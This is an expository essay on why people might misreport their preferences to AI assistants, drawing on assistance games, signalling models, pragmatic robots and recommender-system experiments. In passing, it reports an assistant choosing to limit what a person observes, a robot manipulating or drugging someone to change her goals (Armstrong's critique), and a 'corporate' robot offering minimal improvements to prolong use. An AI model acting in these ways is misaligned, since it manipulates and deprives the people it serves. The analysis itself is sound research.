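# When people have reason to deceive an AI that optimises their preferences

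## Why honesty seems to pay, and what the argument assumes

Value learning is the branch of AI research that aims to build systems that infer what people want and act on it. An *assistant* here means an AI system that acts for one or more people, called its *principals*, and tries to satisfy their preferences. An assistant can't observe anyone's preferences directly, so it relies on evidence that people supply, such as instructions, settings, star ratings, and demonstrations of how to do a task. If people distort that evidence, the assistant ends up pursuing something they do not want.

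People lie to car dealers and tax inspectors because the other side's interests differ from their own. An assistant that maximises its principal's payoff has no competing interests, so lying to it seems as self-defeating as giving a taxi driver the wrong address. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved a theorem that formalises this intuition, but they conceded that deception may well arise when more humans and more AI systems take part. For example, a passenger who shares the taxi with strangers, or suspects the driver of selling addresses, may have a good reason to give the wrong one.

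### Misreports, lies and lessons

A person's *true preferences* are what she actually wants. Models represent them as a payoff function with a private parameter, a number (or list of numbers) that only she knows. A *report* is anything she gives an assistant as evidence of those preferences, whether a sentence, a setting, a rating or a demonstration. A *misreport* is a report she chooses because it differs from the one her true preferences would produce. *Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief for gain. When the target is an assistant, that belief is its estimate of the private parameter. Researchers have also defined deception formally in causal terms, which becomes useful with two or more human-AI teams.

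The word "lie" fits this subject badly. On the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement you believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The entry lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the things nobody can lie to under this definition. A demonstration is also not a statement, so someone who fakes a limp, or clicks on videos she dislikes to mislead a recommender, deceives without lying. Some philosophers would extend "lying" to any deliberate attempt to mislead, but "misreport" avoids that dispute.

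A person who skips the question about her budget withholds evidence, but on the traditional definition she has not lied unless the silence is itself an agreed signal. A Californian perjury case of 1987 depended on such a signal. A prospective juror had not raised his hand, which in that setting amounted to answering "no". An assistant that treats a blank field as "no preference" similarly turns silence into a report.

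Some misreports are not deceptive, because they leave the listener with a more accurate belief. A servant who tells a caller that "Madam is not at home" deceives nobody if both understand it to mean that she is not receiving visitors. Similarly, someone who teaches an assistant by simplified example acts differently from how she would if nobody were learning from her, because this gives the assistant a better estimate of what she wants. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan in an interview that people often change their behaviour under observation in order to be more informative.

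### The argument for honesty

The standard model is the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter that fixes it. The paper contrasts this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee with desires of his own. In the assistance game, the players differ only in what they know, and the shared reward gives the human a motive to provide the information the robot lacks.

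In symbols, let $t$ be the principal's true parameter, $r$ her report, and $u(a, t)$ her payoff from action $a$. Suppose the assistant takes the report at face value and picks $a(r)$, the action that maximises $u(a, r)$. She then receives $u(a(r), t)$. By definition $a(t)$ maximises $u(a, t)$ over all the available actions, and $a(r)$ is one of those actions, so

$$u(a(r), t) \le u(a(t), t) \quad \text{for every report } r.$$

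No report does better than $r = t$.

Suppose a traveller's assistant must choose between a flight with a stop and a direct flight that costs €100 more. Her parameter $t$ is the most she would pay, in euros, to avoid the stop. If her payoff from the flight with a stop is 0, her payoff from the direct flight is $t - 100$. The assistant books the direct flight whenever her report exceeds 100.

| Report | Flight the assistant books | Payoff if $t$ = 60 | Payoff if $t$ = 160 |
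|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | with a stop | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | direct | −40 | 60 |

The traveller who minds the stop only a little loses €40 by exaggerating, and the one who minds it a lot loses €60 by understating.

The inequality allows ties. With $t = 60$, reporting 10 or 90 would lead to the same booking as reporting 60. Most ties disappear if she has to report before she knows the fares. Suppose the price gap is equally likely to fall anywhere between €0 and €200, and the assistant books the direct flight whenever the gap is below $r$. Her expected payoff is $(tr - r^2/2)/200$, which peaks at $r = t$, and a misreport costs her $(r - t)^2/400$. Reporting 100 instead of 60 cuts her expected payoff from €9 to €5. Reporting 70 costs her only 25 cents, which a small gain from another source could outweigh. If each euro of exaggeration earned her five cents from such a source, she would do best to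 exaggerate by €10.

An assistant need not take reports at face value; it may combine them with what it already expects. The case for informing it then rests on a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967, and which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, applies to AI systems. Let $p$ be the decision-maker's probabilities, $f$ an action and $E$ a piece of evidence it might receive. Then

$$\sum_{E} p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}_{p(\cdot \mid E)}(f) \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}_p(f).$$

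The left side is the average result of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the result of choosing now. Free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off, and when the decision-maker is a loyal assistant, any gain goes to its principal.

Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell. Alice's assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel, and its estimate of her utility from the booking is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking outright has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18. Her honest answer adds 8. If she always gave the wrong answer and Rob believed her, she would approve only the bookings she dislikes, and her expected utility would be −8. Honesty adds less when Rob is more confident that Alice will like the hotel.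 With an estimate uniform between −10 and 90, asking has an expected utility of 40.5, compared with 40 for booking outright. Neth doubts that real AI systems will satisfy the theorem's conditions, which include maximising expected utility and being certain of updating correctly on new evidence. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask at all, which would waste Alice's honesty but give her no reason to lie.

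Benavoli and colleagues put the same reasoning into a signalling game, a standard model in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one, who then acts. The human's message compares pairs of options. For each pair, she can say that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or cannot tell them apart, so $n$ pairs allow $3^n$ possible messages. The honest message matches her utilities, and sending it is always her best action because the robot maximises her payoff. They had published this result earlier the same year in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the set-up, so the assumptions in the set-up need examining.

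### Four assumptions

The argument uses four assumptions:

1. The assistant serves only this person's payoff.
2. It reads her report correctly.
3. The report changes the outcome only through this assistant's action, so nobody else reacts to it or overhears it.
4. She knows her own preferences.

Each case in the later sections tests one or more of the argument's assumptions. The cases range from one human teaching one robot to many people sending AI agents into the same market.

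An assistant can fail to serve a person without working against her. Benavoli and colleagues describe a rule they call "corporate", under which the robot proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. If the robot knows her tastes exactly and she judges without error, she will accept any improvement on the status quo, so the robot may offer only a slight one, and reaching her best option may take many rounds. They point out that companies which charge by use profit from frequent interaction. A customer who faces this rule has a reason to pretend to be harder to please than she is.

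Even shared tastes do not guarantee a shared payoff. Garber and colleagues consider a human and an AI system that hold different beliefs about the world, a case that Benavoli and colleagues accept as a limit on their own theorem. Suppose the traveller with $t = 60$ has heard of a strike that gives her an even chance of missing her connection, at a cost of €200, and the assistant has not. The direct flight is now worth €60 more to her than the flight with a stop (60 plus an expected 100, less the extra fare). If she honestly reports 60, the assistant will still choose the flight with a stop. She can get the direct flight by reporting any figure above 100, exaggerating her dislike of stopovers to make up for a fact the assistant lacks. Telling the assistant about the strike would also work, if it can use that information.

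Random misreading gives people no motive to lie, but predictable misreading does. Neth imagines a noisy channel that sometimes turns Alice's "yes" into "no". If it garbles one answer in ten, asking her is worth 15.4 in the first hotel example, down from 18. In the second it is worth 36.4, so Rob, who is more confident there, should book without asking. But as long as Alice's answer gets through more than half the time, telling the truth gives her the better chance of getting what she wants. If an assistant instead always knocks a fifth off the figures people give it, a traveller with $t = 120$ should report 150, so that the assistant ends up with the right number.

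How people convey what they want also matters, because even a sincere prompt can misinform an assistant. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between lotteries and also wrote a prompt for an AI agent that would later make similar choices for them. About half conveyed their preferences better through their choices and a quarter through their prompts, while for the remaining quarter the method made no difference.

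The assumption that nobody else reacts to the report is the easiest to overlook, because it isn't visible in the formula. In $u(a(r), t)$ the report appears once, inside the assistant's action. If another party sees the report and responds with $b(r)$, the payoff becomes $u(a(r), b(r), t)$, and the proof no longer shows that $r = t$ is the best choice. Suppose the airline overhears the traveller with $t = 160$ and raises the extra fare to whatever she reports, as long as she still buys. An honest report then leaves her no better off, while a report of 110 leaves her €50 better off. The assistant is still loyal to her, and her misreport is meant to mislead the airline. Philosophers discuss the same pattern in a wiretap example, where Mickey tells Danny on the telephone that the pick-up is at midnight, and both know that the FBI is listening and that the words are for its benefit.

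Reporting may also be a burden in itself, if only because it takes time. Benavoli and colleagues first model messages without a penalty, then add one that increases with length. The penalty gives a busy person a reason to say less without deceiving the assistant, though the assistant may learn no more from silence than from deception.

The argument assumes that people know what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who sincerely asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. His request differed from what he wanted, but he did not intend the difference, so it was not a misreport. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the usual idealisation that people have well-defined, consistent preferences and answer accordingly, and contrasts it with a study of kidney allocation in which people became indecisive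 when their answers had moral weight. It also raises the question of whether the "true" values behind such answers correspond to anything real. If they don't, the parameter $t$ has no definite value, and neither honesty nor misreporting has a clear meaning.

Evidence from chatbots is mixed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the priorities people state with what they reward, using PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. Stated priorities matched broad profiles of the answers' attributes, but on average they had almost no match with text features designed to stand for those attributes. Specific requests matched better, as requests about length tracked the weight people gave to length. People seem to know roughly what they value but to be poor at predicting which concrete features of a text will please them.

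Benavoli and colleagues allow one exception to their theorem. A person may truly prefer a new option but be about to pick the old one through a lapse of judgement. If she foresees the lapse, they argue, her best message is one that makes the robot rate the old option higher. This is a gain only when judged by her passing inclination, because by her lasting preferences she has talked the robot into the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues expect the exception to disappear when the person and the robot interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to later work.

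### Best responses, equilibria and strategyproofness

When other people's choices affect the outcome, the best report depends on what they do. Game theory has three useful terms for this. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff when the others' choices stay fixed. For example, if the assistant takes the traveller's figure at face value when booking and nobody else reacts, reporting the true figure is a best response. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium because no driver gains by moving to the right. A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof because voting against one's favourite can only help the other side.

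Strategyproofness is a strong property and easy to lose. If a third option is added to the vote and the option with the most votes wins, a voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for her second choice. Strategyproofness also covers only individuals acting alone, so a group that colludes may still gain. With one principal and an assistant that treats her report as true, the inequality above amounts to a proof of strategyproofness, but an easy one because there are no other reports to consider.

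Honesty in equilibrium is a weaker guarantee, because it gives each person a reason to be truthful only while the others keep to their equilibrium strategies. The honest equilibrium may also be one of several. Even a single principal and a loyal assistant can settle into a bad one. If she rates its work at random, the assistant does best to ignore her ratings, and while it ignores them, she gains nothing by rating carefully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed the best pair of strategies for a human and a robot who can coordinate in advance, but left open how two independent players would arrive at it.

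## One human teaching one robot: the paperclips and staples game

In an assistance game, the human and the robot act in the same environment over a series of steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the chance that a pair of actions leads to each next state, and a reward function with a private parameter, which they write $\theta$ instead of $t$. The definition also includes a starting distribution and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Both players know how likely each value of $\theta$ is at the start, and both observe every action. Their shared reward at each step, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, depends on the state $s$, both actions and $\theta$.

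A robot can share a person's reward without sharing her appetites. For example, a robot that watches someone every morning can infer that she wants coffee, and it should make coffee for her without wanting any itself.

The argument for honesty also applies here. Because the human and the robot have identical payoffs, the human can't gain by leaving the robot with a worse belief than she could give it without using more time or materials. A bluff helps a poker player because an opponent who knew her cards would use that knowledge against her, which a robot that shares her payoff would not do. But a demonstration takes time and materials, unlike the messages in the basic signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, so a human may stop before the robot knows everything.

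Finding the best pair of strategies seems hard because the human must think about what the robot will infer, the robot must think about what she expects it to infer, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this regress by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before the human learns $\theta$, the coordinator gives her a table that pairs each possible value with an action. When she acts, the coordinator rules out the values that the table paired with other actions, tells the robot what to do, and issues a new table. The game then becomes a problem for a single decision-maker who is uncertain about one fact. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which general algorithms exist. With ten world states and five possible values of $\theta$, the POMDP has fifty hidden states. The robot needs to remember only its current belief about $\theta$,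 not the whole history of play. The problem may still be slow to solve, and its solution assumes that the human and robot agreed on their rules in advance.

### Working through the example

The human and the robot each move once. The human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

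The game is easiest to analyse from the last move, when the robot chooses what to make. The rewards are linear in $\theta$, so its choice depends only on $m$, its average estimate of $\theta$. Its expected reward is $90(1-m)$ for staples, $90m$ for paperclips and 50 for the mixture, so it makes the mixture when $m$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose first that the human ignores the robot and maximises the value of her own two items. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if above. She makes one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three options are equally valuable. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it estimates 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

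A human who foresees these responses can choose between three totals:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

One of each beats two staples when $92(1-\theta) < 51$, or $\theta > 41/92 \approx 0.446$. It beats two paperclips when $92\theta < 51$, or $\theta < 51/92 \approx 0.554$. She should make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between these thresholds. If the robot learns that she does this, two staples imply an average $\theta$ of about 0.22, and one of each still implies 0.5. The robot has no reason to respond differently, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

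At $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 on her own move by choosing one of each. That choice raises the value of the robot's batch by 4.1, from 45.9 to 50, and the total from 46.92 to 51.

Most people in this game have nothing to gain from such a lesson. Only about 11% of the values of $\theta$ lie between the thresholds, and averaged over all values, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.27. For values from 0.4444 to 0.4457, a fully informed robot would make the mixture, but the human still makes two staples. Teaching would reduce the value of her own items by about 0.11 and improve the robot's batch by less than that, so she withholds information without wanting to mislead anyone.

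### Teaching and deceiving

At $\theta = 0.49$ the human makes one of each, although she would rather make two staples if this choice were all that mattered. This is a misreport as defined earlier, but whether it deceives the robot depends on how the robot interprets it. A robot that assumes she is working only for herself concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, which is off by 0.01. If she had made two staples, it would have estimated 0.25, which is off by 0.24. Strictly speaking, she has caused a false belief for gain, but that belief is much closer to the truth than the one literal honesty would have produced. A robot that knows she is teaching correctly concludes that $\theta$ lies between 0.446 and 0.554.

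*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the role of convention with a human who can press a red or a blue button and a robot that then fetches a red or a blue object. Pressing the button of the opposite colour works as well as matching the colours if both players use that code, though matching seems more natural. Under the opposite-colour code, someone who wants the red object and presses the blue button is being honest.

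One way to tell teaching from deceiving is to ask what happens if the robot discovers the human's strategy. A bluff loses its value when the opponent sees through it, but a robot that understands how it is being taught can respond at least as well as before. The human shares the payoff, so she has no reason to hide what she is doing.

She may still have trouble making herself understood. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a setting in which a human tells a robot which of several options with unknown payoffs to try. Treating her actions purely as messages can give the best possible learning, but the pair can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes those messages differently from how she encodes them.

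Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues showed in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) how such a pair can learn a code by playing repeatedly. The human sees a new preference each round, while the assistant sees only her action and the resulting reward. The two learning rules run in polynomial time, and over many rounds the pair earns at least about 63% (a fraction $1-1/e$) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. The human's rule rarely changes her code, and the assistant's rule adapts quickly when it does. The guarantee assumes that the sequence of preferences does not depend on how the game has gone, which might fail for a person whose tastes respond to what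 the assistant does.

### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger simulated task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. The robot learned from the human's route by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is roughly optimal. Halfway through the task, the robot started again from a random square and had to collect reward by itself.

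The expert human took the route with the highest reward. The instructive human gave up some reward so that the features her route covered would resemble what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her preferences. In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive human visited both valuable areas.

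Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two policies with either 3 or 10 features in the reward function, using 500 randomly drawn reward parameters in each condition. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through ignorance, the error in its estimated rewards, and the difference between the routes implied by the estimated and true rewards. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that demonstrations are optimal. But the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was running, which real users seldom do.

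A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her route. If it expected perfect rationality, many reward functions predicted the same route, so she could not show it which one was hers. She taught it best when it expected something in between. The staples game has the same problem. A human who maximises perfectly on her own move makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5, so the robot cannot tell from that move which of those values is hers.

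### A robot with the wrong model of her

So far the robot has interpreted the human correctly or almost correctly. Suppose instead that a heating system starts from a prior guess that people want 20 °C and gives their requests only half weight, because it treats them as imprecise. Someone who knows that she wants 23 °C and says so gets 21.5 °C. If she asks for 26 °C, she gets 23 °C. If her discomfort is the square of the error, it is 2.25 when she reports honestly and zero when she exaggerates. In general, if a robot moves a fraction $k$ of the way from its prior guess $m$ to her report, she can get the temperature she wants, $t$, by reporting $m + (t-m)/k$.

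This exaggeration leaves the system with an accurate estimate. If she were as unsure of her wishes as the system assumes, she would gain nothing on average by exaggerating. She also needs to know how the system errs. If an update has made it take requests literally, asking for 26 °C gives her a loss of 9. When she can't tell which version she has, exaggerating this way is better for her than honesty only if the chance of an update is below one in five.

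Sometimes the human has no way to exaggerate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. They start with two stacked blocks, and the human adds one more, then the robot does the same. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

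A literal robot interprets her move as if she were building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to start at the side, while someone who wants the tall one is equally likely to start at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds that she wants the wide shape, which raises the robot's probability from $b$ to $2b/(1+b)$. With $b = 0.2$ this is one third, so the robot builds the tall shape anyway. Placing her block on top would make it certain that she wants the tall one. When $b$ is below one third, nothing she can do on that move will get her the wide shape.

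A *pragmatic* robot expects the human to be teaching. A block on top is the clearest signal for the tall shape, so the robot assumes that a teacher who wants that shape will put her block there. It therefore reads a block at the side as a request for the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac proved that a single round of this reasoning reaches an optimal equilibrium when it gives each goal its own actions and the human gives up nothing by taking them.

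The trouble comes if she isn't teaching. The table gives the pair's average points when $b = 0.2$ and the robot's prior is accurate.

| Robot | Human | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pragmatic | teaching | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| literal | teaching | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| literal | literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| pragmatic | literal | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

A literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then spoils it. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the four pairs come in this order, with ties allowed, in every game with a common payoff. A teaching human does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is the best response to teaching. With a literal robot, a teaching human does at least as well as a literal human, because a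 human starts teaching only if it helps with a literal robot. A literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. Mistaking a literal human for a teacher therefore leads to a result at least as bad as the opposite mistake.

Lazarski and Fisac answer that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. The block example partly supports them. If all the humans are literal and the robot starts with $b$ below one third, the pragmatic robot still earns more points than the literal one when more than a third of the humans in fact want the wide shape. The pragmatic robot's responsiveness is most useful when its initial guess about people is badly wrong.

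In simulation, pragmatic robots can look much better than literal ones. Fisac and colleagues simulated a cook and a robot preparing one of four recipes, where only the cook knew which one. With a moderately noisy cook, the pair made the right dish 97% of the time when she taught and the robot interpreted her actions pragmatically, compared with 46% under the literal method. But this cook behaved just as the pragmatic robot assumed she would.

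The pragmatic robot's advantage disappeared when Milli and Dragan used data from real people. Sixty online participants had moved through grids in which tiles of three colours were either safe or lost them points. Some earned points only for their own route, while others knew that a learner would study their route and that they would also receive the learner's points. Even from people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately than the pragmatic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The literal model was the best fit for 89.7% of the participants who were not teaching, but the teaching model was the best fit for only 70.0% of those who were. Simulating that mixture of people lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance.

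A more accurate model of human behaviour would not necessarily help a robot infer people's preferences. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, yet assigns a lower probability to the preferences that produced it. They suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach. In the 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan added that a system that stays uncertain about the reward can avoid some spurious conclusions, but will still draw bad ones from systematically biased feedback. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that decides when to ask clarifying questions, and tests it on simulated users designed to differ from its model of a user.

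### Estimates that reward a lie

An assistant's statistical method can also give people a reason to lie, even when the errors in its data average out to zero. In *The Model Selection Curse* (2018), the economists Eliaz and Spiegler study a "statistician" who shares a person's goals and acts on her behalf, using her report about herself and data from other people. To avoid mistaking noise for a real effect, he ignores a personal characteristic unless it seems to make a large enough difference.

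Suppose the ideal dose of a drug is 10 units for non-smokers and 11 for smokers. A statistician has one measurement of the ideal dose for each group, and each measurement is 1 unit too low with probability 3/4 or 3 units too high with probability 1/4, so the errors average zero. He uses a patient's answer about whether she smokes only if the two measurements differ by at least 4, which happens only when he measures 14 for smokers and 9 for non-smokers. Otherwise he gives everyone the same dose, and her answer doesn't matter. When the measurements are 14 and 9, a smoker who tells the truth gets 3 units too many, and one who denies smoking gets 2 too few. If harm grows with the square of the error, a smoker is better off lying.

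She gains by lying because her answer matters only when chance has exaggerated the difference. Eliaz and Spiegler proved that honesty is optimal again if the errors are symmetric around zero, or if the statistician always takes the characteristic into account and has the same number of measurements for each group. More data may not help if the penalty for including a characteristic stays fixed. Practitioners usually reduce the penalty as their samples grow, but Eliaz and Spiegler left open whether they reduce it fast enough. Eliaz and Spiegler (2022) found similar problems when there are several characteristics. Caner and Eliaz (2024), in *Should Humans Lie to Machines?*, gave conditions under which Lasso, a popular method of this type, leaves people with no reason to lie when the sample is very large.

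### Seeing different things

The human and the assistant may also observe different parts of the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) found that allowing more communication never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together. It also found that if either can tell the other everything it observes, the other can safely make the decision alone.

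If a human doesn't state her preferences, an assistant may have reason to interfere with what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), this can be the best strategy even for an assistant that shares her payoff. If she simply picks whatever looks best at the moment, limiting what she sees can let the assistant learn more about her preferences from her choice. This motive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences directly, so a truthful report can spare her from being tested. The assistant may still hide some information to make her decision easier if she makes more mistakes when she has more information.

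### Preferences that the robot can change

All these models take $\theta$ as fixed and assume that the human knows it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, criticised this approach in a series of posts that included *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He objected informally that people do not fully know their own values, and that they are neither rational nor irrational in the tidy way the models assume.

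In one example from that debate, a person who has never taken heroin says she doesn't want it, but after taking it she says she does. The right phrasing of the question could reverse either answer. Armstrong worries that a robot which treats such answers as evidence of a fixed $\theta$ will steer her towards whichever answer is easier to satisfy. In his formal version, the robot can first manipulate her, for example by drugging or tricking her, and she then pursues different goals. An observer could describe her as someone whose values the robot corrupted, or as someone who always wanted one thing if drugged and another if not. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so the robot can't tell them apart without a further assumption about which influences count as corruption.

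Critics replied in the comments that a consistent learner would not behave this way. If the robot understands that it caused her answer, it learns nothing about $\theta$ from that answer and has no reason to cause it. If it doesn't understand this, it won't think of arranging the answer. A robot that updates by Bayes' rule also can't expect to push its belief in a chosen direction. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that she wants something, the probability it expects to assign after any question is, on average, still 30%. Another commenter asked how an AI could be expected to work out what someone wants if that person can't.

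The reply about consistent learning works if $\theta$ is fixed before the robot first acts. It is a weaker reply to Armstrong's second description, in which the robot leaves the human's conditional preferences unchanged but chooses which condition holds. A person who foresees this influence may have a reason to misreport her preferences even to a loyal assistant. If she expects the robot to do something that will make her say yes later, she may do better to overstate her objection now, so that the robot never takes the first step.

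## One user and a recommender or chatbot that only partly serves them

The human in the paperclips game misreported only to teach the robot or to correct for its mistakes, because the robot shared her payoff. Commercial assistants usually serve other goals too. A recommender, the software that chooses which videos, songs or products a person sees next, may earn its owner money from every click. A chatbot's training may reward it for pleasing people, and its developer sets rules for it to follow. A user can then gain by deceiving the assistant, even if nobody else is involved.

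### Skipping a video to protect tomorrow's feed

Suppose a user opens a video app today and again tomorrow. Today it offers her a cat video. She clicks on every cat video, and each is worth 2 to her. She clicks on only seven in ten documentaries, but each one she clicks on is worth 5, so a documentary in her feed is worth 3.5 to her on average. The recommender earns the same from every click, so it would favour cat videos if it had learned her habits. If she clicks today, it replaces $k$ of tomorrow's documentaries with cat videos.

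Clicking gains her 2 today and loses her $1.5k$ tomorrow. If the click replaces one documentary, she should watch the cat. If it replaces four, she loses 6 and should skip it. In general, let $v$ be the value of today's video, $c$ the value of a place in tomorrow's feed that holds more of the same, $w$ the value of that place otherwise, and $\delta$ the weight she gives to tomorrow relative to today. Skipping pays when

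$$\delta k (w - c) > v.$$

With four documentaries at stake, she should skip as long as she gives tomorrow more than a third of the weight of today.

The skip is deceptive because it leads the recommender to underestimate how readily she clicks on cat videos. A human teaching a robot loses nothing when the robot works out her strategy, but this user would. The recommender gets 0.3 extra clicks on average from each documentary it swaps for a cat video, so it would make the swap as soon as it worked out her strategy.

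How much she gives up by hiding her interest depends on what she thinks the recommender records. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), which also uses the example of a cat video, points out that a user who thinks the algorithm tracks only likes can watch the video and withhold the like. She then loses nothing by hiding her interest, so any gain tomorrow justifies it. If she thinks it tracks viewing time, she has to stop watching early.

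Some users may watch less of what a system recommends because they don't want their opinions to change. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that what they watch influences them. These users can prevent or limit the shift in their opinions by watching fewer recommendations, and still get some enjoyment from the platform.

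### An experiment with a music player

Cen and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour to shape future recommendations. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online, and excluded those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour, which left 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them.

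The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no such information. The player actually chose every song at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

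Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. The group without information fell in between, about three ratings from each of the other two. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. This fits the two-day model, since they seem to have given up some listening in order to improve what they would hear later.

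Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations also made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls, which the instructions never mentioned. Information about the algorithm had much the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations, which is harder to explain. If people were trying to steer the algorithm, those who expected recommendations should have responded more, since they had something to gain. Habits from services such as Spotify may explain why the effect was similar.

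The experiment shows that people adjust their signals, mostly by sending more of them. The evidence that they hide what they like comes from a survey the participants took afterwards. About 47% described steering the algorithms they use in everyday life, and 28% said they did not. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely across ten runs. Two participants described concealing their tastes. One avoided giving a thumbs-up to songs they liked, so that similar artists wouldn't fill their feed. The other pressed "like" on videos they disliked, and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them. A third participant was trying to teach the algorithm, and gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands.

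Other surveys suggest that such behaviour is common. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60% said they acted to influence their future feed. About 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. Some of this group avoided videos they found embarrassing, and others avoided videos they enjoyed but did not want to "clog" their feed. Most of the 100 people surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) had also engaged with or avoided content to change their recommendations.

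### When the recommender wants what the user wants

The obvious remedy is a recommender that maximises the value of the feed to the user instead of her clicks. It would keep recommending documentaries even if its data included her clicks on every cat video, so she could watch the cat videos without worrying about what it would show her tomorrow.

Haupt and colleagues found that users may distort their behaviour even when the recommender shares their payoff. In their model, the recommender learns a user's tastes from what she watches in a short trial phase, then chooses one type of video to show her. Her payoff is 1 for watching a video she likes and −1 for watching one she dislikes.

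In a version of their example, a majority and a slightly smaller minority both like mainstream videos, but only the majority ever enjoys sport and only the minority ever enjoys opera. One minority user likes nine in ten mainstream videos and nine in ten opera videos. The trial phase is so short that, if she watches everything she likes, she will watch an average of only 0.3 videos of each kind.

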